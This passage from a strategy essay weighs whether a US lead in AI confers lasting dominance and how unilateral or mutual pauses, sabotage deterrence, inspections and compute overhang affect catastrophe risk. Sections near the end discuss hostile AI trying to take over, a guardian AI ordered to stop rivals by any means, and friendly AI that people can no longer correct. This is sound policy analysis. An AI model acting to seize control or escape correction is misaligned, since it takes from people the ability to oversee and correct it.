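If the claim about usable power is true, a leader that pauses loses power as the gap narrows. If only the claim about lasting dominance is true, the lost months matter little unless the holdout crosses the threshold first and keeps control of what it builds.

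Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that AI might make domination possible in principle, but not soon or by means the winner would find morally acceptable. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still could not keep the governments it wanted in power. A smaller advantage might let a country win a war with heavy losses, or get better terms in negotiations, but not dictate to everyone else.

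### What a few months' lead can do

Cyber operations best support the claim about usable power, because a country can use a better model for them almost as soon as it has one. An attacker with a model like Anthropic's Mythos could have exploited the same flaws during the months that defenders spent repairing them. But the advantage ends once the rival has an equally good model or the defenders finish their repairs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that states with strong cyber forces have rarely done severe, targeted damage with them, even in wartime. That record predates the current models, so it may not last.

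Other military uses take longer because, as Bauschard objects, a country still has to turn a better model into weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who cite similar doubts by Ding and Dafoe, add that robotics may have progressed too slowly for AI to manufacture large numbers of weapons quickly. CNAS, a Washington think tank, makes a similar point in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. A state with AGI would still have to apply it to particular jobs and do them more cheaply than by other means, which CNAS thinks might sometimes be unworkable.

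Like Prasad and Welch, Arbel and Tokson (2026) see no finish line in military AI. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, they describe each side as continuing to accumulate dangerous capabilities that it copies from the other. They go further by arguing that a country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening the rival with annihilation. They say a government that wants this should admit it instead of calling it winning a race.

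Their main evidence is how fast AI knowledge spreads. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, and trained their own models on the answers.

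Some technologies spread much more slowly. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leads have lasted for decades because they depend on factories, capital and practical know-how. AI models are easier to copy than either, but the chips that run them are not, which is one reason America's advantage in compute may outlast its advantage in models.

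The diffusion argument shows that each particular advantage is short-lived, but a lead can still be useful because a country that stays four months ahead keeps getting new capabilities four months early. Arbel and Tokson accept that a lead is worth having, as in any other competitive industry, but they do not think it justifies giving up ordinary safety regulation.

### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

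Lasting dominance would also require neutralising rivals' nuclear weapons, as Katzke and Futerman point out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three ways in which AI could weaken nuclear deterrence:

- Autonomous weapons could attack command systems or the nuclear weapons themselves.
- Better intelligence could reveal where a rival keeps its warheads, missiles and submarines.
- Military decisions made by AI or with its help could come so fast that leaders have no time to correct a mistake or call each other.

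Only weapons and intelligence would help the leader disarm its rival. Faster decisions make war more likely for both sides.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that even radically advanced AI could neutralise a nuclear arsenal, because many Chinese, Russian and American systems are not connected to networks. This is a good reason to doubt that hacking would work, but it does not rule out using AI to find and destroy submarines. Even so, an attacker would have to be confident of destroying nearly every weapon, since a few surviving missiles would be enough to retaliate.

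A lead could also raise the risk of nuclear war well before it gave anyone dominance. If China's leaders believed that American AI could locate their missiles, they might keep them ready to launch at the first ambiguous warning, even if the belief was false.

### Whether faster research makes a lead permanent

People who expect a lead to bring lasting dominance usually assume that AI will improve its successors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask how far ahead a country would then need to be. They imagine numbered levels of capability, where a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, a lead of a few months would bring dominance only if AI advanced many levels in that time.

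Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead would bring lasting power. They expect AI self-improvement to have diminishing returns and to be limited by shortages of hardware and electricity that better software cannot remove, so a follower would catch up soon after its own AI began to improve itself. This conclusion seems hasty, because if both countries speed up, the one that started later can fall further behind for some time. Whether it ever catches up depends on how soon the returns diminish.

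Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's stronger reply, which Katzke and Futerman share, is that the speed that would make a short lead decisive could also leave nobody in control of the AI.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country might also come to dominate without attacking anyone, by outgrowing everyone else. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the idea that AI and robots would turn output into more workers, who produce more output. Growth would then get faster as an economy got bigger. In the essay's equation, an economy of initial size Y₀ has, after time t, the size

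Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where k sets the overall speed. With k = 1, take two economies of sizes 2 and 1. At t = 0.4 they have grown to 10 and about 1.7, so the larger is now six times the size of the smaller instead of twice. Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the ratio would have stayed at two.

Forethought says that a leader with a quarter of world output, like the United States, could still be outgrown by a bloc of all the other countries, because countries that trade grow together. To avoid this, the leader would need more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already have that much, and AI might raise the United States' own share above half. Cutting off trade would hurt at first, because no country makes everything it needs, but growth might be so fast that the loss would be brief.

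The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries would copy the leader. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and foreign factories would use them to build the new robots. Stopping this would take a large, coordinated government effort and would mean lost sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made that effort. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that this underrates speed. Ideas leak only as fast as people spy, change jobs and learn, the commenter says, so leaks would not speed up enough to compensate if one country progressed 100 times faster than normal.

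Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND, tests such reasoning in a model of two economies. The leader gets a head start in technology, in how widely it uses AI, and in hardware. Each lead tends to fade as the follower copies and invests. But using AI widely generates lessons that improve it, and better AI spreads further. When chips are plentiful, and the technology lead does not feed on itself, the gap still widens if

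β × ρ > f₁ × f₂

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, ρ is how strongly better technology widens use, and f₁ and f₂ are the rates at which the leads in technology and use would fade on their own. If both fade at 0.2 a year, the right side is 0.04, so a temporary lead grows if β and ρ are each above 0.2.

Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with widely varying assumptions. The table shows how often the gap tended to close, and how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Each cell gives two results, the first for when investment adjusts quickly and the second for when it adjusts slowly.

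| Head start | Gap tends to close | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

In this model, a longer head start hardly changes whether the gap closes, but it makes extreme dominance more common. Losing a few months of lead would therefore matter somewhat, but less than whether the conditions for a widening gap exist.

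The percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. In 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, better technology directly sped up its own improvement. Sytsma drew the strength of this effect uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of all runs assumed that it existed. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that nobody loses control of it. In the runs where the gap widened without becoming extreme, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

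*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND study by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), examines political outcomes using scenarios instead of a model. The researchers reviewed the literature, drafted eight futures and revised them after 26 interviews. The United States gains in two, its adversaries gain in two, both lose power in two (in one case to an AGI coup), and AGI development stops in two. They think the most important factor is whether development is concentrated in one place or spread among many. One country can gain a great deal if it is concentrated, while spread-out development might lead to shared governance or to disorder. They chose the scenarios for their impact, not their likelihood, so the even split does not indicate how likely each outcome is.

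### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from July 1945 to August 1949. No rival had a weapon to match it, so this lead of about four years should have brought lasting power if any lead could.

Forecasts of how long the American nuclear monopoly would last varied widely. Some scientists advising the government expected the Soviet Union to need three or four years to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, spoke of as many as 20. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month, having copied the American design with the help of spies. People who knew the physics made better forecasts than people who trusted in secrecy and industrial superiority, which is a reason to be wary of claims that a holdout would take a long time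 to catch up.

The monopoly gave the United States much less than domination. It used two bombs against Japan in August 1945 and none afterwards. In 1946 it offered to place atomic energy under international control and eventually give up its own bombs, but on terms the Soviet Union would not accept. The monopoly did not prevent Communists from taking over Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the Soviets from blockading West Berlin that summer. President Truman responded to the blockade by supplying the city by air and sending B-29 bombers to Britain as a signal, although those aircraft were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The bomb may have kept the Soviet Union from going further, but nobody can know what Stalin would have done without it.

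America's nuclear monopoly did not let it dictate terms to the Soviet Union, partly because America had few bombs, about 13 in mid-1947 and 50 a year later, and the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe. A preventive war would have been terrible even with a monopoly, and most Americans did not want one. This history supports Mateusz's point that a large advantage need not let a country impose its will.

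The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in ways that could make a lead in AI matter either more or less. AI can speed up AI research, whereas a bomb did not help to design the next one, so a lead in AI might grow where the nuclear lead shrank. A government can also use AI every day for hacking, surveillance and business without crossing a line as clear as the one around nuclear weapons. But America's present lead is only months long. A thief can copy a finished model, whereas the Soviets still had to build a bomb from the plans their spies stole. And China, unlike the Soviet Union before 1949, already has nuclear weapons.

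### Deterrence by sabotage

Prasad and Welch expect a lead to deter rivals, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that a lead approaching superintelligence would provoke them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The paper describes a standoff called *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), named after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

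In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford summarises the argument, which begins with the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. If a rival builds it and keeps control, other states are at its mercy, and if the rival loses control, everyone is in danger. Either way, other states have a reason to stop the project. They could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and attack data centres or power supplies as a last resort. Since every state can expect this, none makes an open bid for superintelligence.

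If this is right, a large lead may be less stable than a small one. A country far behind a rival on the verge of dominance has only a short time to act and, unlike a country slightly behind, no hope of catching up by its own work. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) warns that uncertainty would be enough to cause a strike, since neither government could be sure how close the other was to dominance and each might act on a guess.

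Critics doubt that the threat would work as reliably as the nuclear one. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, stable deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to punish anyone who crosses it, and the current proposal does not meet the conditions for it. American aircraft detected radioactive traces of the 1949 Soviet test within days, but no comparable sign would show when a training run had become intolerable.

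Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that a government could hide its most advanced work, so a rival might attack the wrong data centre. Better algorithms do not depend on any one building, so sabotage could delay progress but probably not stop it permanently. The threat of sabotage also deters a government only if it already believes that superintelligence is either very dangerous or decisive. A leader who thinks of AI as ordinary business software would not realise that anyone might attack over it.

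Escalation is the most serious worry. AI projects may become much harder to hack as they grow more important, partly because AI can find and fix their security flaws. A rival that could no longer sabotage a project quietly could threaten it only with missiles.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", according to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The AI Frontiers article defends the proposal and replies that this criticism mistakes self-defence for aggression, since seeking dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war. It adds that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already prepare for such operations and need little encouragement. This makes sabotage more plausible but not stable, because states can attack each other's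 projects without agreeing on when an attack is justified.

Other RAND work seeks safer strategies. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever AI a rival develops, without trying to win the race or slow it. Sarah Kreps argues nearly the opposite in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), saying that faster development could make the relationship between rivals more stable.

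The sabotage argument has two consequences for a leader considering a pause, and both hold despite the criticisms of the argument. First, stopping well short of superintelligence removes a rival's main reason to attack. Second, a country need not lead in AI to threaten a holdout's project, because sabotage depends more on spies, hackers and weapons than on the best model. CNAS recommends that the United States rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. A paused leader could do both, though a holdout with much better AI for defending its computers would eventually be harder to sabotage.

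### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum combine these doubts into an argument that racing is against a country's own interest. They begin with a game that reflects how supporters of racing see the choice. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. In this game, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does.

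They then change two of the numbers. If both countries race, each gets only 1, because a race increases the risks of losing control, misuse and war. A country that races alone gets 3 instead of 4, because being first may not bring dominance. Racing alone is now no better than mutual restraint, so a country that expects its rival to hold back has no reason to race.

The numbers show only the order of preference, in which a country whose rival is racing still does better by racing too (1 instead of 0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race no matter what. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because one country's restraint makes the other's more likely. They also note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, which could reverse the order.

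Their case is therefore more useful to a leader that can still influence the holdout than to one whose rival has already refused. They also argue only against racing, which in their sense means that a country's main aim is to reach AGI before others. A country that develops AI steadily and stops for safety tests is neither racing nor pausing, so someone could accept every step of their argument and still prefer this kind of pacing to a pause.

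### How Beijing read the slowdown proposals

China's hostile reaction to the American proposals of September 2026 is some evidence against the idea that restraint by one side encourages the other. The commerce ministry alleged technological hegemony, and Stan reports that the state newspaper Global Times gathered three researchers to criticise Amodei's essay. One of them, Xiang Ligang, said Amodei admitted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation, yet asked for restrictions to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

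Two days later Qi collected more opinions in the same newspaper. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said of the American companies, "No company will actually slow down." Ma thought they wanted everyone else to slow down while they kept going. Zhou Mi, who works at an international trade research academy, said Americans expect other countries to treat them as they would treat others. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was milder, criticising fear-mongering and "vicious competition" and calling for open development of AI.

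Global Times chooses its experts, so these remarks show the position Beijing wanted to present, which may not be what its leaders believe. The experts were also responding to a particular proposal that paired a slowdown with tighter limits on China, which a rival unsurprisingly treated as a plan to stay ahead. Stan observes that the ministry also responded to a chief executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy.

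Nobody in these reports considered what China would do if the United States actually stopped, or slowed down without asking for more restrictions, so the reaction is weak evidence about a real pause. It is better evidence that a leader who openly wants to keep its lead will have trouble persuading a rival that its slowdown is about safety. Trading some of that lead for a verified agreement would answer Ma's objection, since inspectors could see whether American companies had slowed.

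### When lost months are costly below the threshold

In the invented timeline, the holdout spends its first 12 months reaching capabilities that the leader already has. The leader's existing systems stay in use, so its defenders can work with each capability before the holdout gets it. During those months the leader loses its lead but doesn't fall behind in AI. If the leader is still paused after month 12, the holdout begins to gain capabilities that the leader lacks, even though nobody crosses the threshold until month 26.

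The harm from the first 12 months depends partly on how long repairs take. If defenders can fix the flaws that a new model finds before the holdout has an equally capable model, a shorter gap does little harm. But if power companies and hospitals need a year to make repairs and the holdout needs only six months to catch up, a pause that shortens the gap further leaves them exposed for longer. This could already be true of today's models.

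Economic feedback is less of a reason to worry about a short pause. In Sytsma's model, a country can pull ahead by using AI widely and investing the income in more hardware, and a pause on frontier research doesn't stop either activity. The leader would lose some of this advantage if customers switched to the holdout's better models, which becomes more likely once the holdout has caught up.

The greatest harm would come if, as Brose warns, AI sped up AI research so much that a gap tended to widen by itself. Sytsma finds that a follower can do far more to change the outcome while the gap is small, and that little works once self-reinforcing research is under way. If the holdout overtook the leader during a pause, the leader would become the follower, so it would need to resume development while the gap was still small.

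## Whether the first arrival ends the danger from the second

Suppose the leader pauses, resumes in time, and crosses the danger threshold first with a system it can control. The holdout is a few months behind. If the holdout then crosses the threshold and loses control of its system, the catastrophe happens anyway, unless the leader has stopped the holdout or can contain the damage.

The value of being first depends on how likely the leader's safe arrival is to end the danger from the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader runs a 20% risk of catastrophe when it arrives and a less careful holdout runs a 60% risk. If a safe first arrival always ends the danger, the total risk is 20% when the leader arrives first and 60% when the holdout does. If a safe first arrival changes nothing, the world has to survive both arrivals. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%, so the total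 risk is 68% in either order.

More generally, let p be the careful country's risk and q the careless country's. Let s be the chance that whichever country arrives first, if it arrives safely, prevents a catastrophe by the other. Putting the careful country first then lowers the total risk by

s × (q − p)

With s at one half, that is 20 percentage points. If s is close to zero, someone who worries only about losing control has little reason to mind who is first, even if the difference in care is large.

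### What stopping the holdout would take

In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight imagines a careful person who solves the problem of building a harmless AI, and a sloppy person who is impressed, builds another AI and kills everyone. Knowing how to build a safe system does not prevent anyone from building an unsafe one. Governments could try regulation, secrecy, limits on chips or mass surveillance, but these are political tasks, and dynomight suspects they may be harder than the technical one.

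A safe AI could help by acting as a guardian against later systems. But many ways of making an AI safe would also make it a poor guardian. An AI that only answers questions, or that works with restricted access to the world, could not do much against one that acts freely. Even a guardian with full access would lose to an equally advanced rival if its safety measures made it slower or less capable. dynomight sees three ways out:

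- People could order the guardian to stop anyone else from building AI, by whatever means necessary.
- They could hope that the guardian's head start is so large that nobody ever catches up.
- They could hope that safety costs nothing in capability.

Ordering the guardian to stop everyone else comes close to giving one country control of the world, which many opponents of a race fear. A lead that nobody can close would be a decisive strategic advantage, but a lead of months may not provide one.

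*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines whether AI under human control could defeat AI that is trying to take over. A hostile AI can break into servers, spend stolen money and manipulate people, while the defenders' owners have to obey the law. The defenders would have advantages too, such as lawful funds, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. The essay rates biology as strongly favourable to attackers at present and computer security as moderately so, though it calls these ratings speculative. An attacker might need to win in only one area, for instance by making a deadly enough pathogen, and good defences elsewhere would not help. So the danger could remain even if researchers learned to align AI.

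A government has more legal freedom than a company, but the holdout's data centres are in another country, so the leader might have to sabotage or attack them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect sabotage between rivals, but a country does not need to have crossed the threshold to carry it out. Arriving first would help only if the new system made sabotage more reliable or less likely to start a war.

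The people in charge might also hesitate. According to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a government is more likely than a company to use its AI to stop everyone else, but also more likely to start a nuclear war by trying. The author still expects governments to seize that power while they can. If nobody does, more and more people will own AI systems that can improve themselves, until one of them causes a disaster.

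Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that better computer security, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. People may not trust even a good AI with the powers it needs for defence. The only workable options may be extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on a friendly AI that people can no longer correct. Many people who want the leader to arrive first would probably reject these options.

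All of these measures take time. In the invented timeline, a leader that resumes in month 12 crosses four months before the holdout, while one that waits until nearly month 16 crosses just ahead of the holdout and has almost no time to stop it. A country that expects to need its system for this purpose should therefore resume while it still has part of its lead, even though this shortens the pause.

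### Why a six-month lead can last twelve months

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, starts from a model of a single AI frontier, the leader's, and adds a second country that follows behind. The follower, or holdout, progresses in two ways, by doing its own research and by copying the leader. Its progress each month is

a + d × G

where a is its own research, G is the gap in capability, and d is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. A wide gap leaves a lot to copy. As the gap narrows, there is less to copy, but the holdout's own research continues.

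If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, then after t months the remaining gap is

G(t) = (G₀ + a ÷ d) × e^(−d × t) − a ÷ d

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + u) ÷ d, where u = d × G₀ ÷ a

Here u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader stops. A holdout that had been keeping pace was covering a + d × G₀ a month, so the raw lead was G₀ ÷ (a + d × G₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives

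(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

With almost no copying, this ratio is close to 1, and a six-month lead lasts about six months. The ratio reaches 2 when u is about 3.9, which means copying supplies about 80% of the holdout's progress. The table applies the formula to a six-month lead in that case, with the initial gap set at 100.

| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap | Monthly progress from copying | Monthly progress from own research |
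|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The holdout closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

Gan calculated how much copying would make AI Futures Project's estimates of the lead and the catch-up time consistent, but he did not measure how much Chinese companies copy. For a four-month lead to take a year to close, copying would have to supply 94% of the holdout's progress. For an eight-month lead, it would have to supply 58%. The formula shows that both estimates can be right, but it is not evidence that they are.

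In the full version of the model, research also speeds up as compute grows and AI improves. Copying then closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the holdout's initial progress. At equal capability, the holdout's own research would go at only 13% of the leader's full speed. That seems low, since Parrack's estimate that a leading American lab would go 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one, given equally good AI, implies about 53%. When Gan keeps the six-month lead but raises the holdout's own research to 42% of the leader's speed, the holdout catches up in 7.6 months, and at 71% it catches up in 6. If Parrack's estimate is closer to the truth, the holdout would probably catch up in less than a year.

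A leader that wants more time can try to reduce the copying. In the full model, halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months. Slowing the holdout's own research by a quarter, for example by restricting its chip supply, lengthens it to 13.5 months.

### What changes if the danger continues

To estimate the risk, Gan again uses AI Futures Project's example of 18 months at full speed from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75% risk of catastrophe for the leader on the way. The danger builds up month by month rather than at a single threshold, and a country "arrives" when its AI outperforms top experts. Three-quarters of the leader's danger falls in the second half of the capability scale, which the leader covers in the last three months if it races. The holdout learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

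Gan runs the model under two assumptions. Under one, the danger from both countries ends as soon as either arrives, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone. Under the other, each country remains dangerous until it arrives itself. These are the chances of a global catastrophe:

| Policy | First arrival ends the danger | Danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
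| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Leader puts 5% of compute into research and 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader puts 0.85% into research and 25% into safety | 67% | 67% |
| Leader keeps monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Leader uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
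| Both countries pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

The leader can pause alone for at most twelve months without the holdout overtaking it. If the first arrival ends the danger, a pause of that length works well, because most of the danger in the race comes from the leader (67 of the 80 percentage points), and safety research during the pause cuts those 67 points to 19. The leader then finishes before the holdout has gone through its own most dangerous months.

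If the danger continues after the leader arrives, the holdout still has to go through the dangerous months, with less knowledge of safety. The leader's care can then prevent only the leader's own catastrophe. This is also why the risk after a two-year mutual pause rises from 7% to 79%. Both countries learn during the pause, but the holdout learns less and later has to get through the rest of the dangerous period itself.

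The assumption also changes which policy looks best. Of the policies in the table that the leader can carry out alone, a 12-month pause followed by a sprint does best if the first arrival ends the danger. If the danger continues, the leader does better to keep going at the slowest pace that keeps it ahead. That takes 47 months instead of 18 and gives the holdout less to copy and more time to learn about safety. At that pace, the two countries finish at almost the same time, so the risk is 67% under either assumption.

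If the first arrival ends the danger, a pause by both countries is hardly safer than an equally long pause by the leader alone. A 12-month pause leaves a 27% risk if both countries stop and a 29% risk if only the leader does. But a mutual pause can last longer without either country overtaking the other, which makes it much safer, and after 36 months the risk falls to 2.3%. Someone who believes that a safe winner can protect everyone therefore has less reason to insist that the holdout join a short pause.

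Safer practice by the holdout matters most when the danger continues. Gan compares a holdout that learns half as fast as the leader's normal rate with one that learns equally fast, and with one that learns at half speed but also adopts half of what the leader discovers about safety:

| Leader's policy, if the danger continues | Holdout learns half as fast | Holdout learns as fast | Holdout adopts half of the leader's discoveries |
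|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| 7.7% of compute for research, 25% for safety | 90% | 51% | 35% |

The 94% risk in a race between equally careful countries is about what two independent 75% risks would produce, since the chance of escaping both is about 6%. After a pause, sharing what the leader has learned cuts the risk from 94% to 47%. So a leader that doubts it could stop the holdout should want to share its safety research, provided the holdout would use it.

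None of these percentages is a forecast. AI Futures Project offered the 18 months and the 75% "for the sake of example", and the six-month lag is the middle of its range for the American lead. The rule that the first arrival ends the danger is also an assumption, which Gan did not derive, and the model includes no mechanism by which the winner would protect anyone. The results also depend on the speed of progress. If the leader needs 36 months at full speed instead of 18, its best pause leaves a 49% risk instead of 29%, even when the first arrival ends the danger.

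### Rules that let the holdout draw level late

In the model, some rules that lower the leader's risk raise the global risk. When Gan ignores the holdout, a ceiling on monthly risk cuts the leader's risk from 75% to 65%. But when the holdout is racing and the first arrival ends the danger, the same ceiling raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. Requiring the leader to do its AI research with older models cuts the leader's risk to 68% but raises the global risk to 87%.

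This happens because a ceiling has little effect while AI is weak but slows the leader sharply once AI becomes dangerous. The holdout keeps copying and nearly catches up when both have very capable systems. It then spends a long time at the most dangerous stage before the leader finishes. Although it never overtakes the leader, its share of the global risk rises from 13 points in the race to 47 under the ceiling.

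AI Futures Project has proposed similar rules, suggesting either a limit on existential risk, such as 1% per month, or a ban on using models less than about nine months old for AI research. It also suggests requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety, which would leave 5% for making AI more capable. It considers a well-run risk limit better than fixed shares of compute, because fixed shares gain most of their extra time while AI is still fairly weak. In Gan's model, that timing makes fixed shares do much better, because the leader is not slowing down just as the holdout is catching up. With 5% of compute for research and 25% for safety, the global risk in the model is 41%.

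The comparison is a little unfair to the risk limit, because AI Futures Project would relax it if China sped up, while Gan's ceiling is fixed. Relaxing the limit whenever a rival approaches would avoid some of the harm, but it would also give up caution when the systems are most dangerous. The problem largely disappears if the danger continues after the first arrival. The ceiling then leaves the risk at 99%, the same as in a race, because the holdout goes through the dangerous months whatever the leader does.

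### How a mutual pause runs short of time

A holdout can also be a country that signs an agreement and secretly breaks it. While the leader and the follower both keep to the pause, the gap between their AI systems stays the same, but their compute keeps growing, which Gan assumes doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later can therefore do research faster and needs less time to reach the leader's frozen position. It would need 12 months if it cheated from the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it started after a year, and 5.74 months if it started after two years.

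This makes a fixed standard for inspections dangerous. Inspectors who need ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start, but if the follower began cheating in month 12, they would detect it only after the follower had caught up.

Gan uses a game to work out when such an agreement stops being worth its cost. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that cheats without an answer gets 3.2. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country resumes work and both get 1. With inspections that make m discoveries a month on average, the chance of catching a cheat within w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). Cheating does not pay if

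m ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w, or about 0.383 ÷ w

A country that cheats without being caught gains 2.2 compared with a race, and each country gains 1.5 compared with a race by cooperating. Neither country will accept inspections that reduce its payoff by more than 1.5. Gan set that reduction at 27 for each unit of m, so m can be at most 0.056. The agreement therefore needs a window of at least 6.89 months to catch a cheat, and the follower's catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9.

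Halving the cost of inspections would keep the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8, while doubling it would mean the agreement was never worthwhile. If the countries also verified that the follower did as much safety research as the leader, the agreement would last until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both. If restarting work after discovering cheating took two months, the agreement would last until month 10.9. The agreement is harder to keep between similar rivals. At the start, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement to be worthwhile at the assumed cost of inspections.

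The payoffs, like the risks, are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. Inspections at the minimum level deter a government that calculates its expected gain, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

The agreement faces a further difficulty if governments believe the model's risk estimates. At first, racing is so dangerous that the leader would stay paused even if another party cheated, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months. At the assumed cost of inspections, the agreement therefore works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

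In this game, the leader can lose its lead to a successful cheat and still arrive first. If the follower cheats from the beginning while the leader waits for 36 months, the follower overtakes it. But once ahead, the follower has nothing to copy, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts with three years of extra compute and still finishes first, in month 39.6. Someone who holds the absolute view would care less about the leader's two years in second place than about what the follower was building in secret with little safety research.

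### Compute that builds up during a pause

The leader's late sprint takes it through the most dangerous stages faster than it would have gone without a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an "overhang" as how much leading labs could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to. It asks whether a lab that stops large training runs would later resume at its old rate or catch up to where it would have been.

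In Gan's model, the leader makes up part of the time it loses to a pause. After a 12-month pause at the start, it needs about 11 months at full speed to do what would have taken 18, so it arrives only about five months late. After a 24-month pause, it needs six and a half months and arrives about a year late. In the invented timeline, by contrast, a 12-month pause delays the first arrival by 12 months, because the leader resumes at its old speed. A pause still reduces risk in Gan's model because the leader learns so much about safety during it.

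Forethought has estimated how much compute, or "dry tinder", would build up under Plan A, in which the United States and China would hold back software but keep building data centres. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much compute as when the deal began, and by 2040 about 10,000 times. AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed, an explosion that would have taken a year when the deal began could take about two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

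Gan's assumptions are milder. In his model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so 100 times the compute makes research 10 times as fast, not 25. A reader who replied to Forethought on LessWrong objects to such figures more generally, because some experiments take a week however many chips a lab has, and researchers need the results before they can plan the next one. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could fit a year of progress into a day. It gives less reason to doubt that they could do it in two weeks or a month, which would still be too short for most governments to react.

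The speed also makes a pause less stable. Forethought points out that as more companies and countries acquire enough compute, any of them could secretly rush to build superintelligence, and each might do so for fear that another will. Banned software adds to the temptation, since researchers would have published better algorithms that a cheat could use at once. *AI breakout time* argues that because today's models already help to build their successors, the last steps towards dangerous AI go faster than the earlier ones. A pause that begins close to the threshold therefore leaves less time to catch a cheat than one that begins well below it.

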